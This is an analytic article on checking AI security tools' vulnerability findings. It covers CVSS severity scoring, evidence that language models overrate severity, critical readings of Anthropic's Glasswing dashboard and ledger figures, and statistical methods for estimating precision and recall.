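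Evaluators who try to reproduce a finding can record one of three outcomes. A finding is confirmed if the effect occurred and came from the claimed cause. It is refuted if somebody identified a specific reason it can't be right, such as a check that stops the attack or a valid test whose result contradicts the claim. Everything else is unresolved, including failed builds and proofs of concept that didn't work. People can then examine all the unresolved findings or a random sample of them. Where running the program can't show whether a finding is correct, they can accept other evidence, such as a written access policy that the code plainly violates.

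## Checking how serious a finding is

A reproduced finding can be anything from a nuisance to an emergency. AI systems usually give each finding a severity rating, which is a second claim that somebody has to check. Wrong ratings cause problems even when every fault is real, because teams drop other work to fix whatever is labeled "critical".

### How CVSS produces a score

The usual standard for rating severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains. An assessor chooses values for eight inputs, and a formula turns them into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0–6.9 medium, 7.0–8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. (Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the studies below mostly use version 3.)

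Four inputs describe how difficult the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether somebody else must act, for example by clicking a link. Three describe the harm to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (keeping the system running). The last input, scope, records whether the attack affects anything outside the authority of the vulnerable component.

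Each value has a numerical weight. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates published vulnerabilities, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula for an attack that stays within scope:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

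Suppose an AI reports that any visitor to a website can overwrite files on its server. The attack works over a network (0.85) and requires no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from anyone else (0.85). The harm to integrity is high (0.56), and the harm to confidentiality and availability is zero.

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

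score = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

The table shows what happens if the assessor changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Score | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.5 | High |
| Overwriting files also lets the attacker read private data | 9.1 | Critical |
| The attack reaches systems outside the server's authority (this uses a steeper formula) | 8.6 | High |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 6.5 | Medium |
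| The attacker needs local access to the server | 6.2 | Medium |

The same fault can therefore be medium, high or critical, depending on what the assessor believes about the server and the attacker.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it matches its designers' judgement fairly well. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, had 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS compare 66 common combinations of inputs. The official scores were on average 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgements, and never more than 0.40 points away. Most disagreements about severity are thus probably about the inputs. (Whether vulnerabilities with higher scores do more harm in practice is a separate question, which the experts' opinions can't settle.)

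### How far trained people agree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four real cases each. One case was a website that let an attacker store a malicious script on a page, where it would run in every visitor's browser. Under the official guidance, this attack requires user action because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% of the raters scored it that way.

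Raters agreed even less on scope. The researchers compared scope ratings for five vulnerabilities, and for each one about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Two raters picked at random would agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their cases again, and 68% of them gave a different severity level at least once. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. The raters were therefore inconsistent, but they did not become stricter or more lenient overall.

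Wunder and colleagues chose cases and inputs that experts found difficult, so agreement on ordinary vulnerabilities is probably higher. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

An evaluator who compares a model's severity ratings with those of a single human rater will count some human inconsistency as model error. Having two people rate each finding independently shows how large this problem is.

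### Models tend to rate too high

Human raters in the repeat survey erred in both directions, but most model errors overstate severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight language models rate 240 bug bounty reports whose CVSS rating the vendor and reporter had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt got the severity level right for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and one rated 91% too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

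The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The causes may last longer. Feng and colleagues examined four reports in depth and identified three:

- The models treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a fault that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what an attacker might do next. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer chose "high". In the example above, that change alone turns 7.5 into 9.1.
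- They mistook great damage for a change of scope. The CVSS documentation describes a fault in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged, because Word and the files are under the same authority, but all eight models chose "changed".
- They filled gaps in the report with the worst case. A high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, which few reports contain.

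More capable models don't necessarily avoid the first mistake. Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a report about a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account. The reporter hadn't claimed this, but Opus scored the fault 6.1 on that basis. After another model rewrote the report to separate observed effects from claimed consequences, Opus scored the fault 4.2.

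Whether 6.1 was too high depends on which published rating it is compared with. NVD scored this fault 3.5, while the bug bounty platform published 8.1. The two ratings differed for three of the four reports that the researchers examined this way, so some of the "errors" on the 240 reports may be defensible ratings.

Models still make mistakes when they score severity from short descriptions. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had models score more than 31,000 CVE descriptions. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged about 79% accuracy across the eight inputs to the severity score. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right only about 15% of the time (0.79⁸), although many wrong inputs don't change the severity level.

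### Claude's ratings and the reviewers'

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a much larger check on newer software faults. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source projects that the model Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of the reviews, and Anthropic did a few itself.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
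| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Precision is 90.6% if a correct finding only has to be real. Only 69% of the real findings were of high or critical severity, so precision falls to 62.4% if a correct finding must also be that severe, which is the figure someone planning emergency fixes needs.

Some of the drop would occur even if the model overrated and underrated findings equally often, because the reviewers only saw findings it had placed at the top of the scale. Those include its accidental overestimates and leave out its underestimates. To separate bias from noise, the evaluator also needs to know how many "medium" and "low" findings the reviewers would rate higher.

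Other comparisons look much better for Claude. In Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, contractors agreed exactly with the model's level for 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level for 98%. Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November has almost the same rates for 1,868 findings (88.0% and 97.9%), along with the full confusion table, which sets claimed levels against confirmed ones:

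| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

The overall rate was 88%, but the firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings. The firms lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. They rated 65% of all these findings high, so a tool that rated everything high would have agreed with them 65% of the time.

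In this table, 1,373 of the 1,430 findings (96%) that Claude rated high or critical deserved that rating. The May figure was 62.4%, or 69% counting only real findings. Claude may have improved, but selection probably explains much of the gap. The table covers only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists what it has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical findings. A finding that Claude rated high and a firm reduced to low was therefore less likely to reach the ledger and count as a disagreement. The contractors' 198 reports in April had also gone through Anthropic's triage first.

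The May figure is therefore a better guide to how reliable a "high" or "critical" label was before review. Anthropic's definitions also don't specify whether the firms see Claude's rating before giving their own. If they do, some of the agreement could come from reviewers accepting Claude's rating because it looked reasonable.

### Hired reviewers and maintainers

Maintainers' ratings are further from Claude's. In September 2026, Garrity looked at the ledger findings that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

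These two percentages put the precision between 47% and 56%. They don't give an exact figure because they don't show which findings both Claude and the maintainers rated high or critical. If the maintainers' 51.3% all fall within Claude's 91.5%, precision is 51.3/91.5, or 56%. If the maintainers instead rated all of the remaining 8.5% high or critical, the overlap is 51.3 − 8.5 = 42.8%, and precision is 42.8/91.5, or 47%.

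Selection could have the opposite effect here. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers are less likely to write one for a trivial fault. If they had rated every finding they received, the share they rated high or critical might have been even lower.

Anthropic says that maintainers often have severity rules for their own project, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. The hired firms take these rules into account, according to Anthropic, and so tend to give lower ratings than Claude. Garrity suspects that Claude made a generic judgement without expert instructions. Both explanations are hard to test because the ledger doesn't include the CVSS inputs. Garrity (2026) also points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Claude, the firms and the maintainers may not have used the same rating system.

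Hired reviewers can apply one standard to many projects, so they are better for comparing tools. Maintainers know their own software better, although a heavy workload can make them stricter, as happened at curl. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer in a dispute, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the fault. That policy is sensible for deciding how quickly to publish, but for measuring precision it is better to report both the reviewers' and the maintainers' ratings of the same findings.

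A low severity rating can also understate the risk, because an attacker may combine several bugs. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. Rating each bug alone misses the severity of the combination, so an evaluator should rate a demonstrated chain as a separate finding.

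### Severity and exploitation

Severity is how much harm an attack could do, and exploitation means attackers have actually used the fault. A CVSS base score doesn't include exploitation. NVD doesn't assess the optional CVSS inputs for current threats or for a particular organisation's systems, so users have to add those themselves.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined two lists of vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation by the end of June. The overall ratio for the period was 1.4%, and Garrity concluded that attackers didn't appear more likely to exploit AI-found vulnerabilities than others.

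The comparison is rough, though fair as a first impression. The 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in a half-year, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in that half-year. The 1.3% is the share of one group of vulnerabilities that attackers have used so far.

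That share will probably rise, since exploitation often comes to light months after publication. The median delay for vulnerabilities newly added to VulnCheck's list was 80 days. Exploitation is also counted only if somebody notices it. Data sources can differ, too. VulnCheck counted about as many vulnerabilities exploited within a month of publication in 2025 as in 2024, while the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed, exploited vulnerabilities with scores of 7 or more, up from 71.

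Most vulnerabilities never have a known attack, whoever finds them, and a maintainer who fixes a serious one in time may prevent an attack. The low exploitation rate therefore isn't evidence that 98.7% of the findings were false or harmless. A rate close to the average also doesn't confirm that the severity ratings were right. Testing the ratings would require comparing exploitation among findings with different ratings, after adjusting for how widely people use each program and how quickly they install the fix, and fourteen cases are far too few for that.

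### A procedure for checking severity

An evaluator can check severity along with validity, using the same sample of findings.

1. Before the review, write down the threat model: who the attacker is, what access they start with, which settings the program uses, and what data is at stake. For a library, state what kind of application calls it.
2. Give two raters the finding, the code and the results of the reproduction. Remove the tool's own rating and any speculation about what an attacker might do next. The raters work separately, with the CVSS documentation open, and record a value and a short reason for each input. If they can show that a further step works, they may count its harm.
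3. Let a program calculate the score. Two of the models in Feng and colleagues' test answered 9.8 for a set of inputs whose correct score is 10.0.
4. If nobody can establish an input, calculate the score for each possible value. In the file-overwriting example, not knowing whether the attacker needs local access gives a range of 6.2 to 7.5, and the level is "medium or high".
5. Publish how often the two raters chose the same level, then have a third person settle the differences.
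6. Put every reviewed finding into a confusion table, with the tool's levels as rows and the confirmed levels as columns. Add columns for "not real" and "unresolved". Include findings that nobody went on to report to the maintainers.
7. For each level the tool claimed, publish the share that was real and the share that was real and at least that severe, with the counts. Give the numbers of raised and lowered ratings as well, since a tool could improve its precision at the top by calling serious faults "medium".

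## Estimating precision when only some findings are checked

Reviewing a finding properly can take hours, so evaluators usually check only some of what a tool reports. Suppose they check 100 findings and 90 are real. They can assume a similar rate among the thousands of unchecked findings only if the 100 were a random sample, or if they can correct for how people chose them.

Let r be the share of findings that reviewers checked, p₁ the precision among those, and p₀ the precision among the rest:

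overall precision = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₀

The review measures only p₁. Random selection makes p₀ equal to p₁ apart from chance, but any other kind of selection leaves p₀ unknown.

Suppose a tool reports 1,000 findings and rates 200 of them high and 800 low. If 90% of the high ones and 60% of the low ones are real, overall precision is (180 + 480) / 1,000, or 66%. A team that starts with the high ones and runs out of time after 100 will measure about 90%. Checking the other 100 high ones would make that estimate more exact but still leave it far above 66%. If reviewers instead start with the findings that look most dubious, they can underestimate precision.

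### Drawing the sample

1. Freeze the tool's complete output on a stated date, merge duplicates and save a copy. Findings that look hopeless stay on the list.
2. Divide the list into strata, which are groups that probably differ in precision. Claimed severity, type of fault, and whether the finding has a working proof of concept are all reasonable choices.
3. Pick findings at random within each stratum. Choose the random seed after freezing the list, so that nobody can arrange the list to suit the draw.
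4. Hide the tool's name, its severity rating and its stated confidence from the reviewers. Mix in some findings with known answers, both real and false, to see how often the reviewers are wrong. Have two people judge part of the sample separately.
5. Keep every finding in the sample. Swapping one that won't build for an easier one brings back the selection that random sampling was meant to remove. If some findings stay unresolved, give the result as a range.
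6. Weight each stratum by its share of the full list, then calculate a confidence interval.

For the last step, let W be a stratum's share of the list, n the number of its findings that reviewers checked, and p the share of those that were real. Then:

precision = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

standard error = √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value for about 95% of random samples.

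In the example, suppose the reviewers check 100 high findings and 100 low ones, and find that 90 of the high ones and 60 of the low ones are real. Pooling the two groups gives 150/200, or 75%. That is too high, because the high findings make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the list. Weighting each group's precision by its share of the list gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 58% to 74%.

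The evaluator can narrow the interval with the same 200 reviews by using most of them on the low findings, which are more numerous and harder to predict. Reviewing 27 high findings and 173 low ones gives an interval of about 60–72%.

The normal-approximation interval is unreliable for small samples. If all 20 findings in a sample are real, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes, gives 84–100%. Both methods assume that findings are independent. Findings from the same project are often all correct or all wrong, for example because the AI based them on the same misreading of the documentation, so an evaluator who samples whole projects should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between projects.

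### The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard

On its dashboard, Anthropic gave these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Count | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
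| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings valid, or 94.2%. If these findings were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.942 × 0.058 / 6,376), or 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be 93.7–94.8%.

However, the sample wasn't random, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. If none of them is real, overall precision is 6,009/37,966, or 16%. If they all are, it is (6,009 + 31,590)/37,966, or 99%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the unreviewed candidates.

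Both extremes are implausible, but a wide range of values between them is plausible. If half of the unreviewed candidates are real, overall precision is 57%, and if 80% are, it is 82%. It isn't clear that less severe findings are less likely to be real. At curl, where OSS Scanner rated nearly all its findings as low severity, the maintainers accepted 91% as real bugs, though that is one project and a different service.

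Reviewing a random sample of 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed findings would measure their precision to within five points, and overall precision to within about four. This would narrow the possible range of overall precision from 83 points to about eight, with 6% as many reviews as the firms have already done. Anthropic could also weight the existing results by Claude's own severity ratings, since the dashboard lets visitors filter its totals by severity. This would correct for selection by severity but not for anything else that affected which findings went to the firms, such as the project or how easy the fault was to reproduce.

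The share of candidates that have been reviewed is falling. In late August, Garrity found 26,153 candidates on the dashboard, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid for the same update. By November, Anthropic had added 11,813 candidates, while the reviewed total had grown by 1,368. The published rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2%, but the lower bound on overall precision fell from 17.5% to 15.8%.

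A tool that raises many candidates and discards the bad ones may still deliver good reports. The precision of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received matters more to them. Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of these reports, so without further assumptions their precision could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. Anthropic warns that the directly reported findings may contain false positives.

### What the firms count as valid

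The firms reproduce each finding before deciding whether it is a real bug. Their "valid" total includes real bugs that someone had already reported, as well as "won't fix" findings, such as bugs outside a project's threat model or in code that normally can't be reached.

Anthropic includes these because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers see the report, so nobody yet knows what the maintainers will decide. This is sensible, but it means 94.2% is close to bug-level precision. Vulnerability-level precision could be much lower, as could the share of findings that were new to the maintainers.

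Anthropic also acknowledges that the firms can be wrong in either direction. If they recognised every real bug but accepted one false finding in five, an observed rate of 94.2% would mean a true rate of 92.8%. That error of 1.4 points is more than twice the margin for sampling error, and reviewing more findings wouldn't reduce it. Hiding some findings with known answers among the rest would help measure this error.

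### Why patches lag

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings, though a slow one. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Valid findings can remain unpatched because a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to understand the report and then write, test and release a fix. Anthropic also takes a project's existing workload into account when deciding whom to contact, which delays sending some reports.

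The fix rate depends heavily on the denominator. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compared the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all the vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found. That gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, but most of those candidate vulnerabilities had never reached a maintainer who could fix them.

Even the 12% patch rate mixes reports that are months old with reports sent in the last week, so a programme's patch rate will drop if it suddenly sends more reports. Grouping reports by the month they were sent and publishing the share patched after, say, 90 and 180 days is better. The maintainers' reasons for closing reports without a patch would be even more useful, because they would help separate false findings from slow fixes.

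### Withdrawn entries and totals that don't match

In September, VulnCheck's Garrity noticed that Anthropic's ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202), and he questioned the claimed 91.4% rate for that reason. By November, the ledger's 7,349 entries included 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn entries and 217 fixes. VulnCheck reports these counts in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and asks how the claimed rate accounts for them.

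Duplicates and withdrawals are weaker evidence against the rate than they look. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate if it describes the same bug as another of its own findings. It may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because the issue was already known, or because someone edited the details and the edited version became a new entry.

If all 419 withdrawn findings had been among the 6,009 valid ones, and all were false, precision would fall to 5,590/6,376, or 88%. If all 1,654 duplicates were also among the valid findings and the evaluator merged them, 3,936 correct findings would remain out of 4,722, or 83%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since many of these entries never went through outside review. But duplicates still matter when counting discoveries, because the total may include the same bug several times.

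VulnCheck also objects that the dashboard and ledger totals disagree. In September the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard had gained 208, reaching 629, while the ledger had gained only 15, reaching 217. This is probably because the ledger doesn't show a finding as fixed until its details become public, which can be well after the patch. According to Garrity's summary of the disclosure policy, Anthropic may wait 45 days after a patch before publishing. If that is the reason, the 15 new entries are poor evidence that fixing had almost stopped.

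Some other mismatches have similar explanations. In September, Garrity counted 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in the CVE list. Anthropic lists an identifier only after the disclosure period has ended and the responsible authority has published it, and one finding can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs includes everything that credits Anthropic, while the dashboard's 230 belong to findings in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found it partly justified and partly based on a reading that the figures don't support.

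Poireault described the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated vulnerabilities. That can't be right, because 3,225 findings had gone straight to maintainers without outside review. Only about 2,050 of the 5,276 entries could have had an outside review.

Between October and November, Anthropic lowered its totals for all findings reported to maintainers, findings reported directly, and findings acknowledged by maintainers. It explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting these and some withdrawn ones. On 8 October, according to Poireault, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. If that figure and the 3,225 in November count the same kind of report, around a third of the bulk reports were duplicates or later withdrawn,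 and maintainers had to deal with them before the totals were corrected.

Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368 and the number of valid ones rose by 1,433, so the number of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367. This drop is unexplained, and it couldn't have happened if the firms had only added new verdicts. They may have reversed some old ones, or Anthropic may have stopped counting some rejected findings. The rise in the share of reviewed findings that were valid, from 91.4% to 94.2%, is therefore not good evidence that Claude became more precise. (VulnCheck's November post gives the earlier rate as 90.8%, but the August counts work out at 91.4%.) A programme can avoid this problem by keeping a dated record of every verdict and every change to it.

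### What the ledger can prove

Publishing the details of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers, so for each finding Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from a document, here using the standard method SHA-3-512. The same document always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash or write a different document with the same hash.

The document behind each hash contains the project, the version, the location and description of the fault, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings known at the time, and a hash of the proof of concept. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

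A match proves that the document existed in exactly this form when the hash appeared, so Anthropic can't have rewritten a vague finding after seeing the fix or raised the original severity rating. It doesn't prove that the finding existed on the "date committed", because that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance on the page. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so outsiders could confirm most dates only roughly.

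A hash also doesn't show whether a finding is correct, since a false report can be hashed too. It doesn't show whether the ledger is complete either. The ledger has 7,349 entries against 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic decides which candidates to enter. Its policy of never removing a hash leaves a visible trace of each withdrawal, and anyone who saves copies of the ledger can check that the policy is being followed. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the commitment date, so they can't tell whether the finding was false or someone merely edited the description.

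The same technique could support a random sample. A company could publish a hash for every candidate, then let an outsider choose 400 of them using a random number drawn afterwards, such as a public lottery result. Reviewers would receive those documents in confidence and check them against the published hashes. The company couldn't drop or improve bad findings after the draw, and it wouldn't have to make any details public before a fix.

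### Thousands of raw findings, 99 reports

In a pilot known as Codename MDASH, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft checked every finding before sending it to a maintainer. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 faults, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases.

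The published figures aren't enough to calculate the precision of the raw findings. If there were 3,000 raw findings, the 99 reports would be 3% of them, but using 3% as the precision would count every duplicate as false, along with any real fault the researchers considered too minor to report. Calculating the precision would require GitHub and Microsoft to publish how many findings they removed at each step and why.

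The benefit to maintainers is clearer. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 99 reports take 50 to 99 hours, and 3,000 raw findings would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours.

The table compares this pilot with three other programmes. One is Microsoft's use of the same system on the Linux kernel, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. Another is a bug-finding initiative covering 70 code bases by Trail of Bits, which keeps running totals in *Issues found*.

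| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

If every fix corrected a real bug, each programme's share of fixed reports is a lower bound on the precision of its reports. Ranking the programmes by this share would be a mistake, because the six projects in the pilot received proposed fixes and had funding from a GitHub security programme, while many of Anthropic's reports had no outside review before they were sent. The reports also differ in age.

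Trail of Bits correctly uses all 2,036 reports it filed as the denominator, including those that maintainers closed. Its page lists 1,357 findings as "reported + confirmed", but these are probably all the reports without a fix, whether or not anybody has confirmed them, because the 1,357, the 466 merged fixes and another 213 fixes awaiting a decision add up to exactly 2,036. Dividing 1,357 by 2,036 gives 67%, but this is therefore probably not a measure of precision.

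### Running the same tool again

Language models usually involve some randomness, so a second run on the same code can produce a different list of findings. The precision measured in one run may therefore be partly due to chance.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find one known vulnerability in each of four WordPress plugins. Each model was given the same five prompts on each plugin, for a total of 20 tasks, and ran every task three times. The table shows how often three of the models found the known vulnerability, and for how many tasks they gave the same result all three times.

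| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same result in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 found exactly seven vulnerabilities in every run, but its result changed between runs for half of the tasks, so a stable total doesn't mean that a model finds the same vulnerabilities each time. Consistency is also a poor measure of quality, because a model that misses the same vulnerability three times counts as consistent. Gemini was the most consistent of the six models but missed the known vulnerability about half the time.

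Some agreement would occur by chance. If a model had the same probability p of success on every task, it would get three successes or three failures with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. That is 32% for Qwen's success rate and 25% for Gemini's. Both models were more consistent than that, as we would expect if some vulnerabilities are easy for a model and others are too hard for it.

These figures measure recall. The 360 reports contained over 1,600 findings, but Neef and colleagues checked only whether each report included the known vulnerability.

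The main issue for precision is how the evaluator combines repeated runs. Suppose a tool reports the same 20 real faults in every run, along with ten false ones that are different each time. Each run has a precision of 20/30, or 67%. Pooling five runs and removing duplicates gives 20 real and 50 false findings, for a precision of 29%. Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs would raise precision to 100%.

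With real tools, a fault may show up in only one run, and a mistake may recur in all of them, like the false SQL injection that appeared in every run of every model in Tal and colleagues' test. To measure how well repetition predicts that a finding is real, the evaluator can stratify findings by the number of runs they appeared in, check a sample from each stratum, and publish the precision for each. The headline figure should come with the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

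Agreement between two tools is usually measured as the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings from both, after matching them by root cause. If one tool reports 60 findings, another reports 50 and they share 30, agreement is 30/80, or 38%. Two precise tools can still have low agreement, because they may be good at finding different things. In Neef and colleagues' test, the leading commercial models did better than the self-hosted ones on a plugin with an SQL injection vulnerability, but worse on one that let attackers run their own code.

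### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Overlap between tools can also help estimate recall for live software, which has no complete list of faults. The method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose tool A finds 40 real faults in a program and tool B finds 30, of which 20 are the same. B found half of A's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there must be 60 in total:

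estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The tools found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct faults, so about ten of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. A's recall is 40/60, or 67%, and B's is 50%. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 59.5, with a 95% interval up to about 70. The total can't be below 50, since the tools have already found that many.

Reviewers have to remove false findings before doing this calculation. If A had also reported 20 false findings and B had reported 15 different ones, the formula would give 60 × 45 / 20 = 135 faults. The estimate will also be too high if reviewers fail to notice that two reports describe the same fault, because they will undercount the overlap.

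The assumption that the tools find faults independently usually fails, because some faults are easy for every tool and others are hard for every tool. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each of two tools has a 90% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each tool finds 36 + 3 = 39 faults, and about 32.6 of them are found by both. The estimated total is 39 × 39 / 32.6, or about 47. Together the tools have found about 45, so by this estimate one or two faults remain, when the actual number is about 55.

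Neef and colleagues' experiment included a hard-to-find vulnerability, in which a plugin stored a visitor's malicious script and later ran it in other people's browsers. None of the six models found it with any prompt in any run, a total of 90 attempts. An estimate based on overlap between those runs could not have accounted for it.

Two runs of the same model are the worst choice for capture–recapture, because any fault the model can't detect will be missing from both lists. Different models are somewhat better, but they are often trained on similar data. A better choice is to compare an AI auditor with a method that works differently, such as a human audit or a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Estimating each type of fault separately also helps, because it reduces the mixing of easy and hard faults.

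Tools can also overlap too little, for example if one concentrates on memory errors and the other on permissions, which makes the estimate too high. But two general-purpose AI tools that examine the same code are more likely to share blind spots, so the evaluator should treat the estimated number of undiscovered faults as a minimum and each tool's estimated recall as a maximum.

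## Choosing what the score rewards

A tool that reports more findings usually finds more real faults and also makes more mistakes. Anyone who ranks tools has to decide how many mistakes to accept for finding one more real fault, and people who decide differently will often rank different tools first.

### Three tools under eight scores

Suppose a program has 100 faults. A cautious tool reports 20 findings, 19 of them correct. A balanced tool reports 80, with 56 correct, and a broad tool reports 320, with 80 correct. Each scan costs $600, and each finding costs $40 to check.

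Let n be the number of findings a tool reports, t the number that are correct, and N the number of faults in the program. Then:

precision P = t / n

recall R = t / N

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

precision within a budget of k reviews = correct findings among the tool's first k / k

cost per confirmed finding = (scan cost + n × checking cost) / t

F-beta combines precision and recall in one number. The evaluator chooses β. F1 weights the two equally, and a larger β gives recall more weight. Substituting t/n for precision and t/N for recall turns the formula into (1 + β²)t / (β²N + n). With β = 3 the denominator is 9N + n, which equals 10t plus nine for every missed fault and one for every false finding. F3 therefore penalises a missed fault nine times as heavily as a false finding.

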